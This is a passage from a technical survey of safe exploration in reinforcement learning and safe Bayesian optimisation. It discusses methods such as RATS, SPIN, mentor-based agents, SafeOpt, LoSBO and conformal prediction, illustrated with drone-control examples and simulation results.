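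In the test of RATS, an agent starts between two bridges, each leading to a goal worth +1, with holes worth −1 alongside. The goal on the right is closer. Neither bridge is slippery at first, but one or both gradually become so. A planner that assumed present conditions would last always went right, and its results depended heavily on which bridge became slippery. RATS always went left, and it did worse than the other planner when only the left bridge became slippery and better when only the right one did. In every case reported, RATS had the best average over its worst 5% of runs, even compared with a planner that knew how the bridges would change but maximised average reward.

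This protects the agent against change, but the agent has to know the present dynamics exactly. The method doesn't address how to learn them safely, which is the harder part of safe exploration. The search also takes a lot of computation. With 100 states, 4 actions and a depth of 6, a full tree could have $400^6$ end points, or about 4 quadrillion. Safety also depends on the reward, because there is no separate safety constraint and a large enough reward could still justify a risky crossing.

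### Replacing a trusted policy

Many systems already have a policy that works, such as a doctor's prescription or a hand-tuned controller. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, keep such a policy until there is strong evidence for a better one. Their guarantee concerns a future episode, $\delta$ episodes after the latest one, $k$:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}},\,k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}},\,k+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

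where $\rho$ is expected performance and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a bad replacement.

The SPIN algorithm estimates how a policy nobody has tried would have done in each past episode by reweighting the recorded rewards. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.6 where the old one took it with probability 0.2, the rewards that follow count three times as much. SPIN then fits a curve to these estimates over time and extends it into the future. To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, refits the curve and repeats this many times. SPIN replaces the trusted policy only if the lower limit of the new policy's forecast is above the upper limit of the trusted policy's. It searches for candidate policies using one part of the data and tests them on another, because a policy chosen for doing well on some data will probably look better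 on that data than it really is.

Chandak and colleagues show that Lipschitz limits on how the environment changes constrain a policy's performance very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and transition probabilities that change by at most 0.001 per episode, a policy's value can still change by up to 9.9 per episode, on a scale from −100 to 100. They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend.

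They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, where a user's interests change with the seasons, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In the diabetes simulator, each episode is a day, and the patient's sensitivity to insulin changes over time. In both, the trusted policy was nearly optimal at the start, and the target was at most 5% bad replacements. The table gives the share of bad replacements in the recommender system.

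| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecasts without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change did worst at the slowest non-zero speed. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so they less often met the confidence level required to replace the trusted policy. When change was slow, the estimates could meet that level and still be wrong. SPIN also improved more on the trusted policy whenever conditions changed (0.28 against 0.12 at speed 1), though the simpler test improved more in a fixed world (0.85 against 0.62). In the diabetes simulation, the two improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept the rate of bad replacements near the target.

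SPIN slightly exceeded 5% at the higher speeds. Its theory allows this because its intervals have exact coverage only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. SPIN also reuses test data, which slightly weakens the test. Sudden shifts break its assumption of a smooth trend, and the method does not apply if the agent's own actions cause the change, as when hard flying drains a battery. The reweighting requires past policies to have taken every action with some minimum probability, so even the trusted policy must occasionally take actions that nobody would choose.

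Comparing a new controller with a trusted one does not ensure safety when conditions get worse. A trusted controller that is safe on a fresh battery may crash on a nearly empty one, and a new controller that crashes slightly less often would still pass the test.

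## Proofs about mistakes that cannot be undone

The bounds on total violations in a CMDP assume that the environment resets after each episode. A drone that crashes in one episode takes off undamaged in the next, so the crash can be counted as one more violation. Some real crashes destroy the drone. A state from which the agent cannot recover is called a trap. When traps are possible, most guarantees about learning fail, even in an environment without noise or change. The guarantees that still hold all assume that the agent has outside help, such as a person to ask or an option that is always safe.

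### Why most guarantees assume recovery

Most guarantees in learning theory are that regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time. Most algorithms achieve this by trying everything often enough to see what works, and later gains make up for early mistakes. This is only possible if the loss from each mistake is limited.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to ensure that. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or treat the damage from earlier episodes as given. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that some measures of regret have the same effect, though less visibly, because they compare the agent only with the best policy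 from whatever state it has reached. For example, after a drone is destroyed in a crash, such a measure records no further regret, because no policy could fly it.

According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret in this forgiving sense for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their guarantees suit an agent that has no way to make a fatal mistake, or one whose owner can tolerate many fatal mistakes.

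### One untried action, two possible worlds

Kosoy gives a short argument that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an agent has two actions. In one world, the first action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other world, the actions are swapped. The agent can't find out which world it is in without acting, and its first action may trap it in the state with no reward.

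Knowing one safe action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a drone earns 0.5 per flight with its present controller gains, and nobody has tried a second set. In one world the drone would earn 1 per flight with the new gains, and in the other they would destroy it on their first use. The worlds look identical until the drone tries the new gains, so it behaves the same way in both until then. If it makes $t$ of its $T$ planned flights before the trial, it loses $0.5t$ in the good world by waiting and $0.5(T-t)$ in the bad world by crashing. These losses add up to $0.5T$ for any $t$, so at least one of them is $0.25T$ or more. Choosing $t$ at random doesn't help, and neither do better sensors or more flights with the old gains.

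Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their classification, a proof can avoid the problem by assuming that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that the agent can ask for help. SafeOpt's starting set and smoothness bound are forms of prior knowledge.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. What happens next in these environments can depend on the whole history, so they include environments with traps, drift and sudden shifts.

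Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ is discounted future reward, scaled so that a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. An agent with policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$ and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. This is a modest requirement because it forgives all past mistakes. Even an agent in a trap can meet it.

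The theorem is that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An agent has access to an event if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed probability of causing the event within a set number of steps. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. An example would be a drone permanently locked in a padded room.

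Suppose the drone has tried a certain dive 1,000 times with poor results. The proof uses an imaginary world that has matched the real one so far, but in which the 1,001st dive brings the maximum reward forever. The drone's experience cannot rule this world out, and an agent that never dived again would do badly in it forever. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every world must therefore dive again if the opportunity keeps coming up. The same reasoning applies after each later dive, and to every other plan. If each dive carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the drone is certain to be destroyed eventually.

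The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Without it, an agent might find near-perfect rewards and have no reason to explore further. They add that the theorem's conclusion holds for the three asymptotically optimal agents they review even without this assumption. A second theorem, about agents that become optimal only on average over time, has almost the same conclusion for situations that make up a lasting share of all steps.

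The theorem sets no deadline, so a drone might wear out long before exploration destroys it. The proof also needs a class of worlds broad enough to include ones that change without warning, like the imaginary world that responds differently to the 1,001st dive than to the first thousand. If a designer could rule out such worlds, this proof would no longer work, although traps would still be dangerous. The mere possibility of change therefore seems to make exploration more dangerous, because an agent that must never miss a late improvement can never stop retesting what failed before.

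### Why a Bayesian agent can stop

A Bayesian agent weighs possible worlds by their probability, and it doesn't have to do well in all of them. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 50% to the second action never giving a reward, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible $i$. The discount factor is 0.9.

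At step 0, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. Trying it once, and going back to the first action if it fails, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

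That is less than 0.5, so the agent does better if it stops exploring. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, and the theorem does not apply to it.

The drawback is that the agent misses changes. If the second action starts to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. The ability to stop also doesn't make the agent safe, because its safety depends on its initial beliefs. If those beliefs make a trap look promising enough, the agent will enter it.

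### Delegating to an adviser

People often know which actions are dangerous but find it hard to write that knowledge down. Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate any step to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that sacrifices long-run value, as entering a trap would, and takes a best action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The adviser can otherwise be quite incompetent, and could even choose at random among the safe actions.

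The algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would have some chance of taking that action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe by assumption; otherwise, the algorithm normally delegates to the adviser. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, which carries a small risk of dropping the true one. Each delegation provides some information about which hypothesis is true, and there is only a limited amount to learn, so delegations become rare.

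Let $\alpha = 1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the agent's horizon is about $1/\alpha$ steps. Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step relative to the best policy shrinks as $\alpha^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $\alpha^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these factors are 0.1 and 10.

With 10 hypotheses, 3 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, however, the bound on the loss drops below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 300 billion steps, or 95 years of flying at 100 commands a second. Even that figure assumes that the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and that mistakes other than traps cause almost no loss. The result is best read as a proof that an agent with very little help can learn the best policy despite traps.

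### Pessimism about anything unprecedented

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps that made an agent lose 30 points on every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and scored higher than its mentor. It also outscored the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is only safe while exploring, because it can still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

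Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that weakness. Their agent keeps just enough of the most probable worlds to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief (unrelated to SafeOpt's multiplier) and chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor would do clearly better under a randomly drawn world and a randomly drawn model of the mentor, or when its own worst case is worth nothing. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

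Their safety proof is almost a mirror image of the one about the dive. Take something the drone has never done, such as flying below one metre. Imagine a world that matches the real one until the drone does it and then pays nothing forever. As long as the drone stays higher, no observation can separate the two worlds, so the imaginary one never loses probability relative to the real one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes the imaginary world into account, and there a plan to fly below one metre right away is worth nothing. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks. With probability at least

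$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

it is never the first to do the unprecedented thing, where $w_E$ is its initial belief in the imaginary world. If $w_E$ is 0.001, keeping the risk to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999$.

The designers do not have to define the danger or even think of it beforehand. But the agent must be able to reason about an enormous set of possible worlds, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is intractable in general. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so if the mentor flies below one metre even once, the agent may do so too.

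### Carrying advice to similar states

Kosoy's proof needs a finite list of states, but a real drone hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that advice carries over to similar states. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action. Their assumption, called local generalisation, is that

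$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the agent is in state $x$ but follows the mentor's advice for state $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

Similarity alone does not prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the states are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, with $L = 1$. Each section has one right action out of two, and advice about one section doesn't help in another. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent with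 a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive result therefore also requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have limited VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how complicated a pattern it can fit. The VC version also requires that the states are not too concentrated. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on the prediction, the agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks for help. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions. Wrong predictions are rare, and each adds at most $L$ times the distance threshold to the risk. With a suitable threshold, the total extra risk goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

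In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without resets and with infinitely many states. If the total extra risk is small, the agent visits states similar to those the mentor would have visited, so it earns similar reward. They measure regret against the reward the mentor would have earned by acting throughout from the same starting state, so a wrecked drone adds regret for every later flight the mentor would have made. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to nearly match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best policy.

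Regret and the number of requests for help both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions. The random requests alone occur on a fraction $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ of all steps.

| Dimensions | Random requests in a run of a million steps | Length of run for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% of steps | $10^{8}$ steps |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
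| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

A drone's position, velocity, orientation and battery charge already make up ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of requests.

### When advice goes out of date

Cohen and Hutter observe that in a changing world, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. Their own theorem handles this fairly well, because it defines events by the whole history. For example, a sharp turn below 20% charge can count as its own event, which stays unprecedented until the mentor makes such a turn, even after a thousand sharp turns on a full battery. But a program must be able to recognise the event from what the agent has observed, so the theorem would presumably not protect against a bent rotor that no sensor registers. More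 specific events also tend to have a lower $w_E$, so the agent has to be more pessimistic.

Kosoy's hypotheses are all fixed MDPs. If the environment changes in a way that none of them describes, the agent still gives old demonstrations full weight and could keep taking actions that the adviser would now avoid.

The 2024 proof by Plaut and colleagues allows the risks to change from step to step, but it requires the mentor's policy to stay fixed and local generalisation to hold at every step. The distance between two identical states is zero, so the proof assumes that old advice about a state is exactly as good as new advice.

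How reasonable that is depends on what the state includes. If the state includes charge, on a scale from 0 to 1, a drone at 20% is at least 0.6 away from any advice it received at 80%, so it will ask again. If charge is missing, the distance can be zero, and the drone will follow the old advice without asking. A change in something the agent does not measure is therefore especially dangerous for this method, because the agent cannot tell that its situation is unfamiliar.

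Time could be treated as an extra dimension of the state, so that advice would count as less familiar as it aged. But the limit on requests for advice grows with the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, and including time would make that distance grow throughout the run. In a long run the limit would exceed the total number of steps, so it would no longer show that the agent becomes self-sufficient. This is an inference from the formula, not a result in either paper, but it is consistent with TVSafeOpt, where drift forces the drone to keep retesting settings.

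### When chance hides a trap

Some actions lead to a trap only occasionally. If a dive destroys the drone once in 10,000 attempts, a pilot who performs it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing a crash.

Asking for help doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to know the risk. Kosoy's adviser must never take the dive if a safer alternative exists, and no human pilot could be sure of that from experience. Cohen and Hutter's agent may copy the dive once the mentor has done it. Its pessimism helps little by then, because if there is no reward after a crash, a 1 in 10,000 risk of crashing lowers the value of the dive by only about 0.01%.

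Plaut and colleagues build chance into the model, since $\mu_t$ is a probability. Their agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions, so a run of lucky outcomes cannot mislead it. But it takes on the mentor's risk, and even a tiny risk per step adds up over many steps. The proof requires the mentor's answers to follow the policy exactly, so it does not cover a tired pilot who occasionally gives a wrong answer.

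### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In the drone example, the agent observes the conditions $x$ before each flight and either stays on the ground, for a reward of 0, or flies with an existing controller. The reward for flying is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between conditions and is positive at the origin, which represents familiar conditions. The reward readings are noisy.

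They prove two impossibility results. The first shows that caution is necessary. If extreme conditions are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always flies in the first round has infinite expected regret.

The second shows that if all conditions lie at distance $T$ in a run of $T$ rounds, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$. The proof again compares two worlds. In the good world the reward for flying is 1 everywhere, and in the bad world it falls steadily with distance to $1 - LT$. A single flight in the bad world causes regret of $LT - 1$, while never flying in the good world causes regret of $T$.

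Their algorithm handles the cases in between. It never flies in conditions more than about $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. It flies in a cube until the evidence shows that flying there is harmful, then permanently abstains there. For a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so with $L = 1$ no flight inside it has an expected loss of much more than 14. Good flights can make up for a loss of that size. Regret grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution of conditions, though only slightly more slowly if there are many dimensions or extreme conditions are common.

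SafeOpt tests a setting only after establishing that it is safe, whereas this algorithm keeps flying until it has established harm. Noise therefore leads directly to more bad flights. When noise is the main source of uncertainty, doubling its standard deviation roughly quadruples the number of flights needed to identify a bad cube. The model also contains no true traps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any single loss in the model, which isn't true when a crash destroys the drone.

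The proof assumes a fixed reward function and conditions drawn independently from one distribution, and Liaw and Plaut leave drifting conditions to future work. The algorithm looks fragile whether flying becomes safer or more dangerous. If the drone abandons a cube because of a bent rotor that it cannot sense, it will not return after the repair, since staying on the ground produces no new readings. If a cube becomes dangerous after a long good record, the old readings will keep its average high through many bad flights, as they do in the version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues used.

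## Computer tests of what happens when the proofs' assumptions fail

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on assumptions about smoothness and noise. It is hard to test what happens when these assumptions are wrong on a real drone, because nobody knows which untested gains are unsafe and each mistake may destroy a drone. On a computer, researchers can generate a function, work out exactly which settings are safe, withhold this information from the algorithm and count how often it tests an unsafe setting.

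Fiedler and colleagues ran such an experiment on SafeOpt in 2024. They generated 100 functions of a single variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They set the safety limit a little below each function's average, so only some settings were safe. SafeOpt started from a safe setting and received a slope limit 10% above the true one. They ran it 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run and fresh noise every time. A run failed if any of its tests was unsafe.

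With so many runs, even rare failures show up. If 10,000 runs on one function produce no failure, the failure rate for that function is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Getting the same evidence from a real drone would take 200,000 flights.

### Fixed multipliers

Fiedler and colleagues found no published implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a multiplier $\beta$ as large as the proof requires. They list papers that fixed $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4.

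They first checked the intervals without running SafeOpt. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and set $\beta = 2$. On average, the intervals missed the true function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible with that average, so the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The design may have contributed to this, because the readings came from settings between 0 and 1 but the check covered settings from −2 to 2. Far from any data, the interval for the function's value is roughly −2 to 2 whatever the readings are, so it always misses a function that goes outside that range there.

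A confidence interval that misses the true value causes harm only if it leads the algorithm to test an unsafe setting. With $\beta = 2$, SafeOpt tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions. The average failure rate across the functions was 3.95%. Both figures matter to someone with a single drone, who faces one unknown function and cannot tell whether it is typical or the worst.

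Trial and error could find a better constant $\beta$, but each trial may crash the drone. A designer who needs every flight to be safe has to choose $\beta$ before the first flight.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore tested SafeOpt with a valid $\beta$. Their version calculates the noise part of $\beta$ from the settings the agent has tested instead of the maximum information gain, which gives narrower intervals. With the true norm of 10 and an allowed failure probability of 1%, none of the 10,000 runs on the worst function failed, but 1,338 failed when the assumed norm was 2.5.

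### Why a large norm limit is no cure

The obvious precaution is to assume a very large norm. The table shows the results of doing so on all 100 functions. Final performance is how far the recommended setting scored above the safety limit, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

| Method | Runs that never began exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
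| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Even with the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs made no progress, because $\beta$ can never be smaller than the assumed norm $B$. With $B = 20$, the intervals are at least ten times as wide as with $\beta = 2$. Repeating a flight narrows the interval only by the square root of the number of flights, so the drone needs at least 100 times as many flights at its starting gains to get an interval of the same width, and these runs had only 20 flights each.

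It is also hard to say what counts as large. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing an RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on the norm. Several give lower limits, which don't help with safety.

The norm also depends on the kernel, so if the kernel is wrong, every choice of $B$ can be too small. Under the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, a single bump of the same shape has no finite norm if its width is less than about $0.71\ell$, which can happen when a designer overestimates the length scale $\ell$. Stenger and colleagues mention reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings.

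The assumption remains common. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known limit on the RKHS norm and assumes Gaussian noise. It correctly argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can certify an untested policy without knowing something about the dynamics. However, some assumptions are easier to check than others.

### Relying on a slope limit alone

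LoSBO, the method in the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own. The name stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It needs the slope limit $L_x$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise in any reading. If a test at $x$ gives a reading $y$ of the distance above the safety limit, a new setting $x'$ joins the safe set when

$$y - E - L_x\,d(x,x') \ge 0.$$

For example, a reading of 0.6 with $E = 0.1$ gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is used in the same way as the lower bound in SafeOpt. With $L_x = 2$, this certifies every setting within 0.25 as safe. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, as long as both limits are correct.

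LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to test next. A bad kernel or a small $\beta$ can therefore waste flights but cannot make one unsafe. This explains how LoSBO beat SafeOpt in the table with $\beta = 2$, since it could explore optimistically without becoming less safe. There is no proof that LoSBO will find good settings, though, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it would explore some functions badly.

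LoSBO had no violations, but its theorem already guaranteed this because the researchers calculated the slope limit from the true function and drew the noise from a bounded range. The test would have been more informative if they had set LoSBO's slope limit too low, as they did with SafeOpt's norm.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting a real slope limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from flights is circular, because those flights must already be safe.

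Finding a useful slope limit can be especially difficult near the point where a controller becomes unstable. Suppose an error is multiplied by $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if $a = 0.9999$ and grown to about 22,000 if $a = 1.0001$. If performance is the final error, a slope limit that covers both values must be at least 110 million, and LoSBO would test only settings very close to those it had already tested.

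The noise limit $E$ is also hard to set, because gusts have no strict maximum. LoSBO judges new settings from single readings and never removes a setting from its safe set, so one reading with an error larger than $E$ can permanently admit an unsafe setting. Noise can also push the reading at a barely safe setting below the safety limit and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the true noise limit in their tests, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

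### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's intervals but estimates the norm as readings come in. The natural estimate is the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction, but this tends to be too low because the prediction is smooth wherever the agent has no data.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that fit the readings so far and differ elsewhere. It averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error to get a threshold. A neural network trained on artificial examples first estimates the true norm, and the algorithm raises that estimate if it is below the threshold. In examples with a true norm of 1, the threshold fell from 5.71 after 5 readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the algorithm becomes less cautious as it collects data.

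The method assumes that the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the real one. This assumption can fail if the real function is very rough, the readings are few and the designer has allowed the random functions too little variation. In one example, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately allowed too little variation. SafeOpt, given a correspondingly low norm of 0.4 for a function whose true norm was 2, tested unsafe settings. PACSBO stayed safe, but only because of the neural network, since the statistical guarantee no longer meant much.

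In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replaced the average with a ranking. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards some of those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. It can discard about 78 functions and still give 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with probability 90%. They also proved that the resulting algorithm is safe, which the earlier paper had not done.

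In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two (1%), well within the allowed 10%. But the proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The researchers built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test was a weak check of this assumption. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, and that their method in effect imposes a prior belief about the function.

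Their simulated control tasks are a harder test, because nobody designed the functions being optimized to suit the method. They trained controllers for six standard tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot run. They then altered the simulators, for example by adding wind to the landing task, so that the trained controllers were still safe but no longer the best. The algorithm had to learn a constant correction to each controller's commands, which meant tuning between one and eight numbers.

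The new algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt with a small assumed norm often violated the limit, sometimes crashing the lander. With a large norm, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. The new algorithm did better partly because it estimated separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function can be smooth near the safe settings and very rough beyond them, and a single norm has to cover both. Smaller regions also allow a finer grid, which helped in the tasks with six and eight parameters.

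Both versions also tuned the controller of a real pendulum without a failure, the first in 15 tests and the second in 30.

### Limiting the violation rate

The score-based method that Avery and colleagues adapted for clinical trials comes from Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Conformal prediction adjusts the width of a model's intervals according to how often they have been wrong. Here the score that sets the width changes after each test by the rule

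$$\text{score} \leftarrow \text{score} + \eta\,(v - \alpha'),$$

where $v$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment and $\alpha'$ is an internal target. Once the score reaches 1, the algorithm uses only its starting settings, so no more violations can occur until the score falls.

The internal target is usually stricter than the real limit, to leave room for a last violation just before the algorithm retreats. For a limit of 10% over 25 tests, with $\eta = 2$ and a score that starts at zero, the internal target is 4.2%. There can then be at most two violations, however rough the function is. The proof is simple arithmetic and needs no kernel, norm or slope limit.

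Zhang and colleagues tested the conformal method and SafeOpt with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt was given the function's norm under the correct kernel but used the wrong kernel. Over 50 tests with noiseless readings, its violation rate was above 30% for much of the run. The conformal method stayed below its 30% limit throughout. It also found slightly better settings, reaching 97.5% of the best value after 20 tests, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% after 25. With the correct kernel and a large enough norm, SafeOpt had no violations and did almost as well as the conformal method (83% against 84.5%, over 20 tests with a 10% limit), so allowing violations helped very little in that case.

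SafeOpt did well in Sui and colleagues' film-rating example, which covered the first four suggestions to one user. When Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 recommendations to each of ten users, with a guessed norm of 3, it recommended films that the users rated below the limit. The conformal method kept the share of such films within each target the researchers set.

Noise can make an unsafe setting give a good reading, and the score then goes down when it should go up. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a test as a violation unless the reading is above the limit by a buffer. For 25 tests and 90% reliability, the chance of noise larger than the buffer can be at most 0.42% per test, which requires a buffer of 2.6 standard deviations if the noise is bell-shaped. Many safe settings then count as violations, and the algorithm retreats more often than necessary.

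The buffer requires knowledge or recordings of the noise. With the inequality that Zhang and colleagues use, 95% confidence in a 0.42% tail requires about 85,000 recorded noise values, far more than a drone operator would collect to plan 25 flights.

In their tests with noise, SafeOpt with the wrong kernel broke the 10% limit too often when noise was low but met the requirement when noise was high. SafeOpt was given the noise level and widened its intervals to match, and the extra width happened to cover the error in the kernel too. The same happened in a simulated chemical reactor. Accurate sensors can therefore make a wrong model more dangerous, because they make its intervals narrower.

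### Noise that varies and noise with heavy tails

Most of these tests used the same noise level at every setting, but a drone's scores may scatter much more with aggressive gains than with gentle ones. A single noise scale $R$ must then be large enough for the noisiest setting, which makes the algorithm too cautious everywhere else. It is more dangerous to measure the noise at the starting gains and use that value throughout, because those gains are usually gentle and $R$ will be too small for the settings the drone explores next.

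The noise may also have heavy tails, which means it looks ordinary on most flights but produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a standard bell curve, but it produces a value beyond four units about once in 400 readings, compared with about once in 16,000 for the bell curve. No finite $R$ satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for such noise, so the usual proof doesn't apply.

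Tokmak and colleagues' December 2025 work on noise requires only a noise distribution that a computer can sample. In every round, the algorithm draws simulated noise values, called scenarios, and takes the largest as its noise limit $\bar\epsilon$. The number of scenarios comes from the same arithmetic as a clean flight record, with a noise value larger than $\bar\epsilon$ counting as a failure. To ensure with 99.9% confidence over all rounds that at most 10% of noise values exceed $\bar\epsilon$, a single safety function needs 71 scenarios in the first round and 171 in round 200. By this reasoning, about 711 recorded values would be enough for the conformal buffer instead of 85,000, since the largest would serve as the buffer.

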